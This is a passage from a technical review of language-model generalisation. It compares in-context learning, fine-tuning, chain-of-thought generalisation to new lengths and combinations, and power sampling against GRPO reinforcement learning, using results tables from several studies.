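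However, a 120° cap covers 75% of a sphere's area in three dimensions and about 94% in ten, so the model had to generalise to only the remaining 6%. More surprisingly, some generalisation appeared with much smaller caps. With caps of 45° (less than 1% of the ten-dimensional sphere) and above, models did better near the opposite pole than the statistically optimal predictor for functions inside the cap, which can never choose a function outside it. The models generalised because they had not fully learned the restriction in their training data.

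Narrow training also had an advantage. With few examples in the prompt, models trained on small caps predicted functions inside the cap more accurately than ordinary least squares, the standard method of linear regression. Training had biased them toward functions inside the cap, which improved their predictions as long as the function being predicted was also inside it.

The two kinds of variety interact. Goddard and colleagues trained 480 models on between 4 and 2,048 functions from caps of different sizes. Models trained on few functions spread over a wide cap fitted those functions and failed on all others. Models trained on many functions from a narrow cap handled new functions only inside that cap. Only models trained on many functions from a wide cap handled the whole sphere.

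These findings are compatible with those of Wang and colleagues, because every function on the sphere is linear. A model trained on varied enough linear functions could learn a general method for linear functions, but training on a million of them did not enable it to learn quadratic ones. Similar thresholds appeared in classification, at about 135°, and for small neural networks, at about 60° or 135° depending on how the researchers sampled the networks. But passing the threshold for one kind of shift doesn't guarantee success on another. Goddard and colleagues cite other experiments in which transformers failed on changed inputs, on a changed relation between inputs and outputs, or on functions at right angles to all the training functions.

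### Chain of thought on new combinations, lengths and formats

Zhao and colleagues tested their claim about distance from the training data in an artificial environment called DataAlchemy. Each input is a short string of letters followed by codes for the operations to perform. The main operations are rotation, which moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, and shifting, which moves the first letter to the end. For "APPL", rotation followed by a shift gives the intermediate string "NCCY" and the answer "CCYN". The researchers trained models with 62,000 to 3 billion parameters from scratch to write both the intermediate string and the answer.

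The models were perfect on the combinations they had trained on. When they had seen three of the four possible pairs of operations and had to perform the fourth, only 0.01% of their outputs were correct in every letter. No outputs were fully correct on pairs containing an operation they had never seen. Scores that give partial credit fell more gradually. The edit distance, which is roughly the share of characters that would need changing, was 13% for the missing pair and 30% for entirely new operations.

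The models often got the intermediate steps right and the answer wrong, or the reverse. Models that had not been trained on two shifts in a row always wrote the correct intermediate string but almost always gave a wrong answer, apparently because they continued with a pattern from training. Models trained on rotation followed by a shift and tested on the opposite order always wrote the wrong intermediate string but always gave the right answer, because the order of these two operations doesn't affect the result. When Zhao and colleagues replaced rotation with reversing the string, for which the order does matter, the answers were always wrong too. A correct answer after plausible steps therefore did not prove that the model had followed the instructions.

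Changes in length and format had similar effects. Models trained on four-letter strings got every string of two, three, five or six letters wrong, and tended to produce four-letter outputs. They did better when the researchers arranged the training text to include a range of lengths. Accuracy fell as the researchers altered more symbols in the question, and inserting an unfamiliar symbol usually lowered it more than replacing or deleting one.

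Zhao and colleagues found that models that had failed on a new pair of operations quickly learned it when it made up about 0.015% of the fine-tuning data. They describe this as a patch that slightly extends the range of familiar tasks. But so little data could hardly have taught the operations from scratch, so the models may already have learned most of what they needed and lacked only examples showing that the operations could be combined in this way.

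To test larger models, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned the general language models LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B on the same kind of string task. The table gives the percentage of outputs that were completely correct.

| Test | LLaMA3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Two steps, as in training | 100 | 100 |
| One step | 0 | 0 |
| Three steps | 0 | 0.26 |
| New pair of familiar operations | 8.52 | 0.01 |
| 5% noise in the question | 32.30 | 9.96 |
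| 30% noise in the question | 1.09 | 0.22 |

The failure at one step is the most striking, because one step is easier than two and is part of the two-step task. An example from one of the models trained from scratch suggests how it happens. After training on double rotations, the model was asked to rotate "AABD" once, which gives "NNOQ". It wrote extra letters to fill out the chain and returned "AABD", the result of rotating twice. It had learned to always perform two steps instead of the number the question specified.

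### More steps than in training

Other models have learned to continue for as many steps as a problem needs. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) used a task in which the input lists the links of two separate chains in no particular order, then gives a starting point on one of them. The model has to name the end of that chain, which it can do by writing down each point in turn. They trained a single-layer transformer by reinforcement learning and rewarded only the final answer, so no example showed it the steps.

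In one experiment, each chain had 12 points, and every training problem started at most four steps from the end. The researchers then tested the model on problems that needed up to eleven steps. It solved all of them by following the chain one point at a time.

They also proved that success depends on including simple examples in training. At first the model often jumps to the wrong place, and once it does, it is equally likely to finish at either end. If h is the probability of such a jump and S̄ is the success rate without one, the overall success rate is

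S = (1 − h) · S̄ + h/2.

Close to the end, h is fairly small, so following the links slightly better raises S̄ and earns noticeably more reward. If the chance of a jump is 20% at each step, the model completes a direct four-step route without a jump 41% of the time, but a 40-step route only about 0.013% of the time. From far away, S is therefore close to one half whatever the model does, and the reward gives it almost nothing to learn from. For the simplified model in the proof, training time grows roughly with the square of the chain's length if there are enough simple examples. Without them, the model's behaviour barely changes even after a time that grows exponentially with the length.

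Two general models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, showed the same effect after reinforcement learning on systems of equations. Each system had 15 variables with values of 0 or 1, so guessing would give about 50% accuracy. In every test problem, the longest chain of dependent equations was 14 equations long.

| Longest chain in training problems | Qwen2.5-3B accuracy | Llama-3.2-3B accuracy |
|---|---|---|
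| Always 14 | 52.9% | 50.2% |
| 1 to 14 | 96.2% | 99.3% |
| 1 to 9 | 91.6% | 98.6% |

Training only on problems like those in the test gave results close to guessing, while training on easier problems worked even when all of them were much easier than the test. Variety alone does not explain this, because with three difficulty levels in training, Qwen2.5-3B scored 96.8% when the levels were spread out and 52.9% when all three were hard. Training only on very simple problems also failed, so the model needed some moderately long ones.

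A third model with known pretraining data had about 100 million parameters and was trained on written solutions with two to ten arithmetic operations. After reinforcement learning on problems with 10 to 17 operations, it produced at least one correct answer in 128 attempts for 79% of problems with 20 operations. Training only on 20-operation problems instead gave 43%.

These results count against the idea that distance from the training data alone determines whether chain of thought works. Zhao and colleagues measure this distance by total variation. It was at its maximum of 1 for their three-step problems, which the fine-tuned models almost never solved, and also for the chain problems that needed five to eleven steps, all of which Ran-Milo and colleagues' model solved. The results differ because of what the training data encouraged each model to learn. Always writing two steps is enough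 when every training example takes two steps, but when examples take between one and four, the model does well by repeating one rule until it reaches the end.

The comparison is imperfect because the studies differ in more than their data. One trained models on written solutions and the other trained them with rewards. The chain task also repeats a single operation, and its input always lists the same number of links, so the problems needed more steps but the inputs did not get longer. The single-layer model also had no positional encodings, the signals that mark each token's position in the text, so it could not fail because of position signals it had not seen in training.

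Positional encodings matter in theory too. In *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) analyse when a transformer can learn from short chains of thought to write longer ones. They prove that with standard positional encodings and a fixed set of symbols, it can do this only for problems in TC⁰, a class that constant-depth circuits can solve. Chain of thought should in principle let a transformer compute far more, but the extra power is lost if the model must learn it from shorter examples. The limit disappears if the set of symbols may grow with the problem. The chain task has a separate symbol for every point and link, and its model has no positional encodings, so the model's success does not contradict the theorem. Kraus and colleagues trace the difficulty to repeated copying and to finding the latest occurrence of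 a symbol. In their experiments, adding signpost tokens to the chain of thought improved performance on longer problems.

The model's design can also matter when the data stay the same. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (Chen, 2026) compared ordinary transformers with ones that apply the same layers repeatedly, which lets them do more computation on harder problems without writing more text. On a task of finding paths through a graph, the repeating models worked beyond their training range, while the ordinary ones barely did. This conflicts with the hypothesis of Zhao and colleagues that such failures depend on the data, not the architecture. Their experiments covered GPT, LLaMA and Qwen models, all ordinary transformers with a fixed number of layers.

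### What carries over to large general models

In *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, a blog post replying to Zhao and colleagues, Goedecke argues that the string task involves computation and not reasoning, because it has one fixed procedure, while a model that reasons can notice a mistake and try another approach. Goedecke also objects that a model of about 600,000 parameters is too small to support conclusions about large ones, and that the study never compares the models with people, who also do badly outside their field.

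The objection about size is weaker now that the study includes models of up to 3 billion parameters trained from scratch and fine-tuned models of up to 14 billion. The lack of a human comparison matters for whether the models' reasoning is "genuine", but not for whether their accuracy falls. The objection about the task is stronger, because a model trained only on correct two-step solutions has no chance to learn to check its work or change course, both of which current reasoning models do.

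The results for the study's larger models also don't show what a general model can do without fine-tuning, because Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned them for 24,000 training steps on 128 strings at a time, or about three million strings in total. The failures at one and three steps therefore show how rigid a general model can become after long training on a narrow task, which is a concern about fine-tuning at least as much as about chain of thought. The models reportedly gave random answers before fine-tuning, but the prompt didn't explain that its code meant rotating letters. A more direct test would explain or demonstrate the operations in a prompt to the original model, then vary the number of steps.

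The experiments on in-context learning are closer to how people use frozen models, because the weights stay fixed while new examples arrive in the prompt. They support the sceptical view that examples mostly select and adjust what the model has already learned. How restrictive this is depends on how much the model has learned. A model trained only on linear functions has little to select from, while a large language model has seen arithmetic, code and arguments in many combinations and lengths. The thresholds don't carry over to large language models, because nobody knows how to measure the angle between two tasks described in English. Frontier models now solve problems that nobody had solved when their training data were collected, so the failures of small models on new combinations can't be a general limit on chain of thought.

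The importance of variety in post-training data probably does carry over. This data determines how a reasoning model writes its chains once its weights are frozen. The equation experiments used general models, and the same models either solved long problems or guessed, depending on whether their training had included shorter ones. Users of a frozen model usually can't see which kind of training it had. They can't infer it from a high score on problems of familiar length either, since the models of Zhao and colleagues scored 100% on two-step problems and close to 0% on three-step ones.

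## In-context learning and fine-tuning compared on the same data

Researchers can put new facts or labelled examples in a frozen model's prompt or fine-tune the model on them. To compare the two methods, they use the same data and the same pretrained model for both, then ask questions that the data doesn't answer word for word. Any difference in accuracy then comes from the method or from how well the researchers carried it out.

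### Early comparisons of unequal models

The belief that in-context learning is more robust than fine-tuning came largely from comparisons between different models. *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* (Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues, 2023) cites one by Si and colleagues, which compared GPT-3 prompted with a few examples to RoBERTa-large fine-tuned on a full training set. GPT-3 has 500 times as many parameters, so its better results on shifted data could have come from its size or pretraining rather than in-context learning.

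Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) make a similar comparison in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP* using BOSS, their benchmark of five language tasks, each with one source dataset and three target datasets. The table gives their accuracy figures for sentiment analysis, where the prompted model was OpenAI's text-davinci-003 and the examples in the prompt came from the source dataset.

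| Dataset | Small model, fine-tuned | Large model, no examples | Large model, examples in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews (source) | 90.9 | 82.9 | 84.6 |
| DynaSent, adversarial sentences | 47.4 | 70.1 | 74.9 |
| SemEval, tweets | 49.9 | 66.9 | 68.9 |
| SST, film reviews | 75.2 | 77.1 | 77.2 |

Across all five tasks, the prompted model scored lower than the small fine-tuned models on every source dataset but higher on nine of the 15 target datasets. Little of this advantage came from in-context learning. On DynaSent, the large model was 23 points ahead without any examples, and adding examples gained only 5 more. Yuan and colleagues also chose target datasets partly because a fine-tuned model did badly on them, which put fine-tuning at a disadvantage. They acknowledge that the large models may have seen some of the datasets in pretraining.

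The same results include each large model's scores with and without examples. Source examples raised text-davinci-003's score by an average of 3.1 points on the source datasets and 4.9 on the target datasets, so its average gain held up under the shift. With source examples, the much smaller LLaMA-7B gained an average of 9.3 points on the source datasets but lost 2.5 on the target datasets. Two large losses account for that negative average. In one, examples from Civil Comments, a set of online comments labelled for toxicity, raised accuracy on that dataset from 67.7% to 89.7% but cut it from 43.7% to 20.2% on an adversarially altered version.

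### Equal models and equal numbers of examples

Mosbach and colleagues removed the difference in model size by testing both methods on the same seven OPT models from Meta, which range from 125 million to 30 billion parameters. They gave each model 16 examples, either in the prompt or through fine-tuning. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The examples came from RTE and MNLI, and the test for distribution shift used HANS, whose sentence pairs share most of their words. For example, "the judge thanked the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer thanked the judge", but a model that relies on shared words will answer that it does.

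With RTE as the source, fine-tuned models scored higher on HANS than prompted models of the same size, by 12 points at 6.7 billion parameters and 11 points at 13 billion. With MNLI, the differences were 9 and 8 points. The two methods were within about 3 points of each other below 3 billion parameters and within 2 points at 30 billion. But a difference in model size alone can reverse the conclusion. With RTE, the largest prompted model scored 11 points higher than the smallest fine-tuned one.

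This is good evidence that fine-tuned models can generalise to shifted data, but weaker evidence that fine-tuning is the better method. Most of the models prompted with MNLI examples did no better on HANS than always giving the most common answer, so fine-tuning often beat models that had learned little from their prompts. Mosbach and colleagues also conclude that fine-tuning does better at 30 billion parameters, but this seems to depend on choosing the fine-tuned checkpoint with the highest accuracy on the target data. That requires labelled target data, although they found 50 examples were enough to identify good checkpoints.

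*Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* repeated the comparison on its artificial languages, with 18 models of up to 13 billion parameters. Each language is a set of token strings that a grammar can produce. After learning from sample strings, a model passes the test if it gives higher probability to new valid strings than to invalid ones that differ by a single edit. Fine-tuning usually did better on the language the model had learned. On five related languages, with one to five grammar rules changed, the two methods performed about the same, and both succeeded only on the closest language.

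The two methods differed more when the grammar stayed the same but the tokens changed. In-context learning did worst with tokens that had rarely appeared in pretraining, while fine-tuning was much less sensitive to them. When the researchers returned to MNLI, they found, as Mosbach and colleagues had, that fine-tuning did better on shifted data. They suspect the results differ because of the flaws in natural datasets that had led them to use artificial languages.

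### Invented facts

These studies used many examples to illustrate one task. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) instead taught a model individual facts and tested whether it could use them in ways the training text had not shown. They used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and replaced real terms with nonsense words such as "femp" and "glon", or used fictional celebrities, so that the model could not answer from pretraining. Without the new facts, the model scored near chance on the tests where they checked this.

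For the in-context route, they put the whole training set, or a large part of it, in the prompt. They scored both routes by comparing the probabilities that the model gave to the possible answers. The tests were of three kinds:

- Reversals: the training text states a relation in one direction and the test asks about the other.
- Syllogisms: the answer follows from two statements, such as "all glon are yomp" and "all troff are glon".
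- A larger knowledge structure: 2,200 short articles describe 110 categories of animals and objects, with real relationships between them but invented names.

The paper reports most results as charts, which show the following pattern.

| Test | Fine-tuned model | Same facts in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Fictional celebrities, reversed | Near zero | Nearly perfect |
| Nonsense comparisons, reversed | Weaker | Noticeably better |
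| Simple syllogisms | Somewhat above chance | Much better |
| Larger structure, rephrased facts | Weaker | Somewhat better |
| Larger structure, reversals | Above chance | Clearly better |
| Larger structure, syllogisms | Weaker | Clearly better |
| Larger structure, categories with only one known fact | Poor | Hardly better |

In-context learning was better overall, but fine-tuning generalised in some cases. In the larger structure, other facts could support a reversed answer. If a model has learned that "birds include eagles" and that eagles have wings, the second fact makes "eagles are a type of bird" more plausible even if the model never reverses the first. Some syllogisms can be solved similarly, by associating words that occur in related statements.

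The advantage of in-context learning also depended on the model and the material. Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, a smaller model, did worse on some tests, including syllogisms, with the facts in its prompt than after fine-tuning. Replacing the celebrities' names with nonsense words substantially reduced the larger model's in-context accuracy. In a separate test, the model had to learn from examples an invented operation on formulas, similar to taking a derivative. In-context learning did better with few examples, but only fine-tuning improved as the number grew. The shift to new combinations of familiar formulas made little difference.

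### One reversal by both routes

Suppose the training text includes the sentence "femp are more dangerous than glon". In the test, the model must choose between "glon are less dangerous than femp" and "glon are more dangerous than femp".

With the sentence in the prompt, the model can use both names and the relation between them to predict the next word after "glon are". Its pretraining data contained many comparisons in both directions, so it has learned that if A is more dangerous than B, then B is less dangerous than A. It only has to apply this pattern to two new names to make "less" more probable than "more".

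Fine-tuning instead trains the model to predict each word of the sentence from the words before it. One effect is to raise

P(glon | femp are more dangerous than).

But the test depends on whether

P(less | glon are) > P(more | glon are).

Raising the first probability doesn't directly affect the comparison. The test prompt also omits the original sentence, so the model can't apply the pattern for reversing comparisons unless it first retrieves that sentence from "glon", the word that ended it in training.

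The celebrity test shows that fine-tuning can push accuracy below chance. In the training data, one group of celebrities appeared only with the name before the description ("Daphne Barrington is the director of…"), and a second group appeared in both orders. The model then had to name celebrities in the first group from their descriptions. The fine-tuned model always chose names from the second group, because those were the only names it had learned to write after a description.

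Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) argue in *Latent learning* that training on a text mainly teaches a model what the training task made explicit, and often fails to teach what the text only implies. A model trained on "Plato taught Aristotle" can say whom Plato taught but may fail to say who taught Aristotle, even though it could answer both questions if the sentence were in its prompt. But training works well for regularities that recur across many examples. This helps explain why fine-tuning held up in the experiments of Mosbach and colleagues, where the model had to learn one task from many examples, but did not hold up with isolated facts.

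The problem seems to extend beyond fine-tuning. According to Recall's *Stanford CS25* (2026), a summary of a talk by Lampinen, small models trained from scratch on 20,000 relations also failed on reversals held out of training. The same models could recall the original relations and reverse relations placed in the prompt.

### Adding inferences to the fine-tuning data

If a model can draw an inference in context, its developers can have it write the inference down and then train it on the result. Lampinen and colleagues prompted a language model to rephrase and reverse each training sentence, so that "trillips are taller than zax" also produced "zax are shorter than trillips". They also gave it the full training set and asked what followed from each document combined with the others. Fine-tuning on both the original and generated text matched in-context learning on the celebrity reversals,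 beat it on many other tests, and also helped the smaller model.

This success rules out storage and reasoning ability as causes of the difference, since the model's weights can store a reversed fact and the model can derive one. Ordinary fine-tuning didn't make the model carry out the derivation. The generated text made implications of the original facts explicit without adding outside information.

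However, the remedy works partly by removing the distribution shift. The instructions were to include reversals, so the new training data contained statements in the same form as the reversal tests. Categories with only one known fact remained difficult. In practice, a developer would have to guess which inferences future users will need. *Latent learning* proposes avoiding this guesswork by retrieving the original text into the prompt when a question arrives. In its experiments, a retrieval system that always found the relevant text improved generalisation on many of the tests, provided training had also taught the model to use information within a single context.

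Another hybrid fine-tunes a model on prompts that contain labelled examples, to make it better at using such examples. *Contrast Matters* (2026) tested this with four models on translation, database queries and converting sentences into formal commands. Models trained with randomly chosen examples gained little from closely related ones at test time. Models trained with closely related examples did worse on questions that had no close match, and were more likely to copy an answer from the prompt. Mixing similar and dissimilar examples in training avoided both problems.

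### Context size, cost and training recipes

Fine-tuning can use any number of examples, while a prompt has limited space. For the OPT models, 32 examples from RTE were too many to fit in the prompt. Current models accept far longer prompts, but they don't necessarily use all of the text well. Lampinen and colleagues found that long contexts caused interference, so for their largest datasets they put only one in eight documents in the prompt. Many facts appeared in several documents, but in-context learning and fine-tuning still did not receive exactly the same data.

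In-context learning also takes more computation per question, because the model has to process the examples each time. With 20,000 tokens of examples and a 200-token question, the prompted model processes about 100 times as much input as the fine-tuned one, unless the system can store and reuse its work on the examples. Fine-tuning takes more computation at the start but can take less overall for someone who asks many questions about the same material.

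*When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) analyzes theoretically when fine-tuning can improve on in-context learning. If all the examples fit in the prompt and the model's internal memory retains them, fine-tuning can add at most the information that the model fails to use in context. Any lead for fine-tuning is therefore a lower bound on that unused information. When the examples don't all fit, fine-tuning can also do better by learning from the ones left out. But the analysis assumes that the examples and the test question come from the same task, so it does not show which method is better under distribution shift.

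Poor training can also make fine-tuning look worse than it is. *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, whose results favoured in-context learning, fine-tuned its models for only two to five passes over the training data. In the artificial-language experiments, the median best number of passes was 7.5 for Llama-2 models and 37 for Llama-3 models. Those experiments didn't search widely over learning rates and batch sizes, so better settings might have improved the fine-tuned models further.

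The invented-facts study scored both in-context learning and fine-tuning by comparing the probabilities of fixed answers, so the model had no chance to write a chain of thought first. A current reasoning model could try to recall the relevant facts in its chain of thought and then combine them. Recall reports that in later experiments, training models to do this with reinforcement learning helped with syllogisms but much less with reversals, because the model still had to recall a fact learned as "A is B" when given only B.

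## Sampling from a frozen model against reinforcement learning, across domains

Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers gives a model much less outside information than labelled examples or new facts do, because the model writes the solutions itself and the reward only marks which ones ended correctly. Some researchers therefore suspect that this training mostly makes a model more likely to write solutions it could already produce, an effect they call distribution sharpening. If they are right, a frozen model could get the same benefit from a better sampling method, without the risk that training on one subject would narrow its abilities. Power sampling tests this idea directly.

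### Sharpening whole answers

A language model gives each complete answer x a probability p(x), the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Power sampling draws answers in proportion to p(x)^α, with α above 1. If one answer is twice as probable as another, a sampler with α = 4 returns it 16 times as often.

Lowering the temperature, a standard sampling setting, looks similar but works on one token at a time. At temperature 1/α, the sampler raises each next-token probability to the power α and rescales before choosing. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, illustrate the difference with two-token answers and α = 2. The answer "ab" has probability 0.40, "ba" and "bb" have 0.25 each, and "aa" has 0. (These add up to 0.90, but rescaling them would not affect the comparison.)

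- Power sampling squares each answer's probability and then adds. Starting with "a" gets a weight of 0.40² = 0.16, and starting with "b" gets 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125, so it prefers "a".
- Low temperature adds first and then squares. Starting with "a" gets 0.40² = 0.16, and starting with "b" gets (0.25 + 0.25)² = 0.25, so it prefers "b".

More generally, suppose one token leads to a single continuation with probability ε, and another leads to N equally likely continuations with total probability ε′. Power sampling favors the first token whenever ε > ε′ / N^(1 − 1/α). With α = 4 and N = 16, the first token needs only a little more than an eighth of the second's probability. Karan and Du see this as a form of planning, because it avoids tokens that lead only to unlikely continuations. But if a correct solution has many equally good wordings, power sampling is biased against it for the same reason.

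*Scalable Power Sampling* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which sharpening helps. Asked for 2 + 2, a model either plans a calculation (probability 0.4, right 95% of the time) or guesses (probability 0.6, right 55% of the time). Ordinary sampling is right 71% of the time. With α = 4, low temperature reaches only 74% because it makes guessing more likely, while power sampling reaches 86% because the planned correct answer is the most likely complete answer. If guesses were right only 25% of the time, ordinary sampling would still be right 53% of the time, but the wrong guess would become the most likely complete answer and power sampling would cut accuracy to 34%. A distribution shift could cause such a change, and the sampler could not detect it.

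### The block-by-block algorithm

Turning p(x)^α into actual probabilities would require a sum over all possible answers, which is far too many to compute. Karan and Du use the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm instead, which needs only the ratio between two answers. It builds an answer in blocks of 192 tokens:

1. The model writes the next block at temperature 1/α.
2. The algorithm picks a random position anywhere in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything from there to the end of the block.
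3. The algorithm replaces the old text x with the new text x′ with probability min{1, [p(x′)^α · q(x | x′)] / [p(x)^α · q(x′ | x)]}, where q(x′ | x) is the probability of proposing x′ when the current text is x.
4. After ten such attempts, it moves on to the next block.

The q terms correct for the model being more likely to propose some rewrites than others. With unlimited attempts, the answers would follow the power distribution exactly. The sampler generates about NT/(4B) times as many tokens as ordinary sampling, where N is the number of attempts per block, B is the number of tokens per block and T is the number of tokens in the answer. For the average MATH500 answer of 679 tokens, the multiplier is 8.84. It grows in proportion to the length of the answer, so with the same settings it would be about 85 for an answer of 6,500 tokens.

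### The comparison with GRPO

Karan and Du compared power sampling with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that rewards each sampled answer relative to the others for the same question. They trained the GRPO models only on the training problems of MATH, the dataset that MATH500 comes from. The other three benchmarks are outside that domain. HumanEval has 164 programming tasks, GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions, and AlpacaEval 2.0 has 805 general requests. GPT-4-turbo judges whether each response to these requests is better than its own. The table gives percentages for one answer per question.

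| Model and method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 | 1.6 |
| – low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 | 2.1 |
| – power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 | 2.9 |
| – after GRPO | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 | 2.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary sampling | 49.8 | 32.9 | 27.8 | 7.1 |
| – low temperature | 62.8 | 52.4 | 30.3 | 5.3 |
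| – power sampling | 70.6 | 62.2 | 31.8 | 8.6 |
| – after GRPO | 74.0 | 56.1 | 35.4 | 7.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, ordinary sampling | 40.0 | 21.3 | 27.3 | 14.8 |
| – low temperature | 47.8 | 58.5 | 29.3 | 18.2 |
| – power sampling | 50.8 | 73.2 | 36.4 | 17.7 |
| – after GRPO | 40.6 | 13.4 | 35.9 | 16.7 |

Karan and Du conclude that power sampling roughly matches GRPO in mathematics and can outperform it in other domains. The evidence for the second claim is weaker than the table suggests.

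On HumanEval, power sampling solves 94 problems with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, while GRPO solves 88. Low temperature alone solves 84, so it accounts for three quarters of power sampling's gain over ordinary sampling. Power sampling's largest lead, 59.8 points, is over a Phi-3.5 model that GRPO had made worse at programming and hardly better at mathematics, so it is better evidence about one unsuccessful training run than about reinforcement learning. On GPQA, GRPO leads by two and seven questions for the two Qwen models and trails by one for Phi-3.5. On AlpacaEval, power sampling leads GRPO for all three models, but by less than a point.

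Training the Qwen models on mathematics with GRPO also improved their scores outside mathematics, by 21 and 23 points on HumanEval and by 12 and 8 points on GPQA. Power sampling produced larger gains on HumanEval and smaller ones on GPQA.

With so few questions, chance also affects the scores. In *Sample Where You Struggle*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran the original sampler on Qwen2.5-Math-7B with eight random seeds. It averaged 72.1% on MATH500, 55.1% on HumanEval and 33.9% on GPQA, all below the published scores. On these averages, the sampler's HumanEval lead over GRPO shrinks to 1.4 points, less than the standard deviation of 2.3 points across seeds. On GPQA the standard deviation is 4.1 points, so a single run is hardly enough to tell the two methods apart. Guo and colleagues did not rerun GRPO, whose scores also vary by chance.

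The HumanEval result reverses on a fourth model, DeepSeek-Math-7B, where Ji and colleagues report 52.4% for the GRPO version, 47.0% for the original power sampler, and 48.7% for their faster one. On GPQA, their sampler scores 36.4% and GRPO scores 33.3%, but low-temperature sampling beats both with 43.0%.

The case for leaving the weights unchanged is stronger when users draw several answers. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, Karan and Du found that power sampling had a higher pass@k than GRPO for every k above 1. It also beat ordinary sampling until the two converged at large k. When Ji and colleagues drew eight answers to each of 100 MATH500 problems, 83.3% were duplicates after GRPO, compared with 62.5% with their power sampler. HumanEval is a partial exception, since the GRPO model had better coverage than ordinary sampling until k reached 16.

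### Harder problems in the same subject

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, repeated the comparison with newer models and harder mathematics. They trained GRPO models on about 17,000 mathematics problems, after removing those that duplicated problems from two of the AIME years later used for testing. They again ran power sampling with α = 4 and ten attempts per block. The table below includes greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token.

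| Test and model | Greedy | Ordinary sampling | Power sampling | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500, Qwen3-4B | 71.8 | 71.1 | 73.5 | 84.4 |
| MATH500, Qwen3-8B | 74.6 | 76.0 | 78.5 | 89.3 |
| MATH500, Llama-3.2-3B | 46.8 | 46.2 | 49.7 | 59.3 |
| AIME 2024, Qwen3-4B | 16.7 | 10.0 | 9.6 | 23.1 |
| AIME 2024, Qwen3-8B | 20.0 | 20.0 | 16.7 | 26.7 |
| AIME 2025, Qwen3-4B | 13.3 | 9.6 | 13.8 | 22.9 |
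| AIME 2025, Qwen3-8B | 23.3 | 20.8 | 20.4 | 26.3 |

On MATH500, power sampling scored 2.35 to 3.5 points higher than ordinary sampling but about 10 to 11 points lower than GRPO. On AIME, it never clearly beat greedy decoding, which takes no more compute than a single ordinary answer. Each AIME year has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points, but power sampling trailed GRPO in all four comparisons. With power sampling, the share of responses without a final answer also rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share ending in repetition from 6.7% to 13.1%.

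Part of the difference from Karan and Du's results comes from the baseline. Karan and Du used a temperature of 1 for ordinary sampling, which produces many careless errors, while Zhang and colleagues used 0.6. Compared with low-temperature sampling, power sampling gained 3.0 to 7.8 points on MATH500 in Karan and Du's study, much closer to the gains Zhang and colleagues found.

The two studies also test different shifts. HumanEval and GPQA tested the GRPO models outside mathematics, the subject they were trained on, while AIME tested them on harder mathematics problems. Power sampling's failure on AIME therefore doesn't contradict its results in programming, and those results don't suggest that it can solve harder problems. Zhang and colleagues tested only mathematics, so their stronger GRPO models might or might not keep their lead in other subjects.

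Difficulty can't fully explain the different results, since both studies used MATH500. On that benchmark, power sampling scored 3 to 4 points below GRPO with the Qwen2.5 models and about 11 points below with the Qwen3 models. Whether sampling "matches reinforcement learning" depends partly on how much the training improved the model.

Answer length may explain some of the difference. In the earlier study, MATH500 answers averaged 679 tokens with power sampling and 671 after GRPO. On AIME, the Qwen3-4B model's answers averaged 3,248 tokens before GRPO and 6,504 after. Each extra token multiplies an answer's probability by a number no greater than 1, so sharpening tends to favour short answers, whereas GRPO had trained the model to write long ones.

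### The few tokens that reinforcement learning changes

To see where GRPO's gain comes from, Zhang and colleagues ran Qwen3-4B before and after training side by side on the same text. When the two versions' most likely next tokens differed, they used the trained version's token, and otherwise they sampled from the untrained version. They tested several variants of this method on 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025.

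| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 10.0% |
| – power sampling only where the model was uncertain | 9.8% |
| – answer forced to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| – "Alright", then its own likeliest token at each disagreement | 14.7% |
| – trained model's token at each disagreement | 18.4% |
| Trained model | 19.3% |

Taking about 4% of the tokens from the trained model recovered 90.5% of its gain (95% interval 77% to 109%). This is a diagnostic experiment, not a way to avoid training, because both models have to run at every step.

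The trained model usually begins its answers with "Alright." Starting the frozen model's answers with the same word recovered 35% of the gain, more than power sampling did on these problems, and used a tiny fraction of the compute. Fixed rules for the later tokens failed. Reasoning models often write "Wait" before checking a step, but forcing the frozen model to write it at set points cut accuracy to 4.5%. In a sample of successful answers, about three quarters of the tokens borrowed from the trained model were ordinary content words, with no pattern that a simple rule could copy.

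The untrained model generated 96% of the text, which supports the view that it already had most of the necessary skill, but it lacked a reliable way to make a few decisive choices. A classifier given only the untrained model's uncertainty could predict very well where the two models would differ most, yet power sampling at those places did not help. Sharpening favours tokens to which the model already assigns high probability, whereas the untrained model had not ranked any of the borrowed tokens first.

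The mixture also kept more variety than the trained model. With 256 attempts per problem, it solved 67.5% of problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model and 61.6% for the untrained one. The accuracy gained from reinforcement learning therefore doesn't require the loss of variety that often follows it. Zhang and colleagues caution that a finite number of attempts can't show whether training created solutions that the untrained model could never have written.

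### Faster samplers

Several 2026 papers reduce the cost of power sampling. Ji and colleagues prove that its choice of the next token x_t follows

p_pow(x_t) ∝ p(x_t)^α · ζ(x_t),

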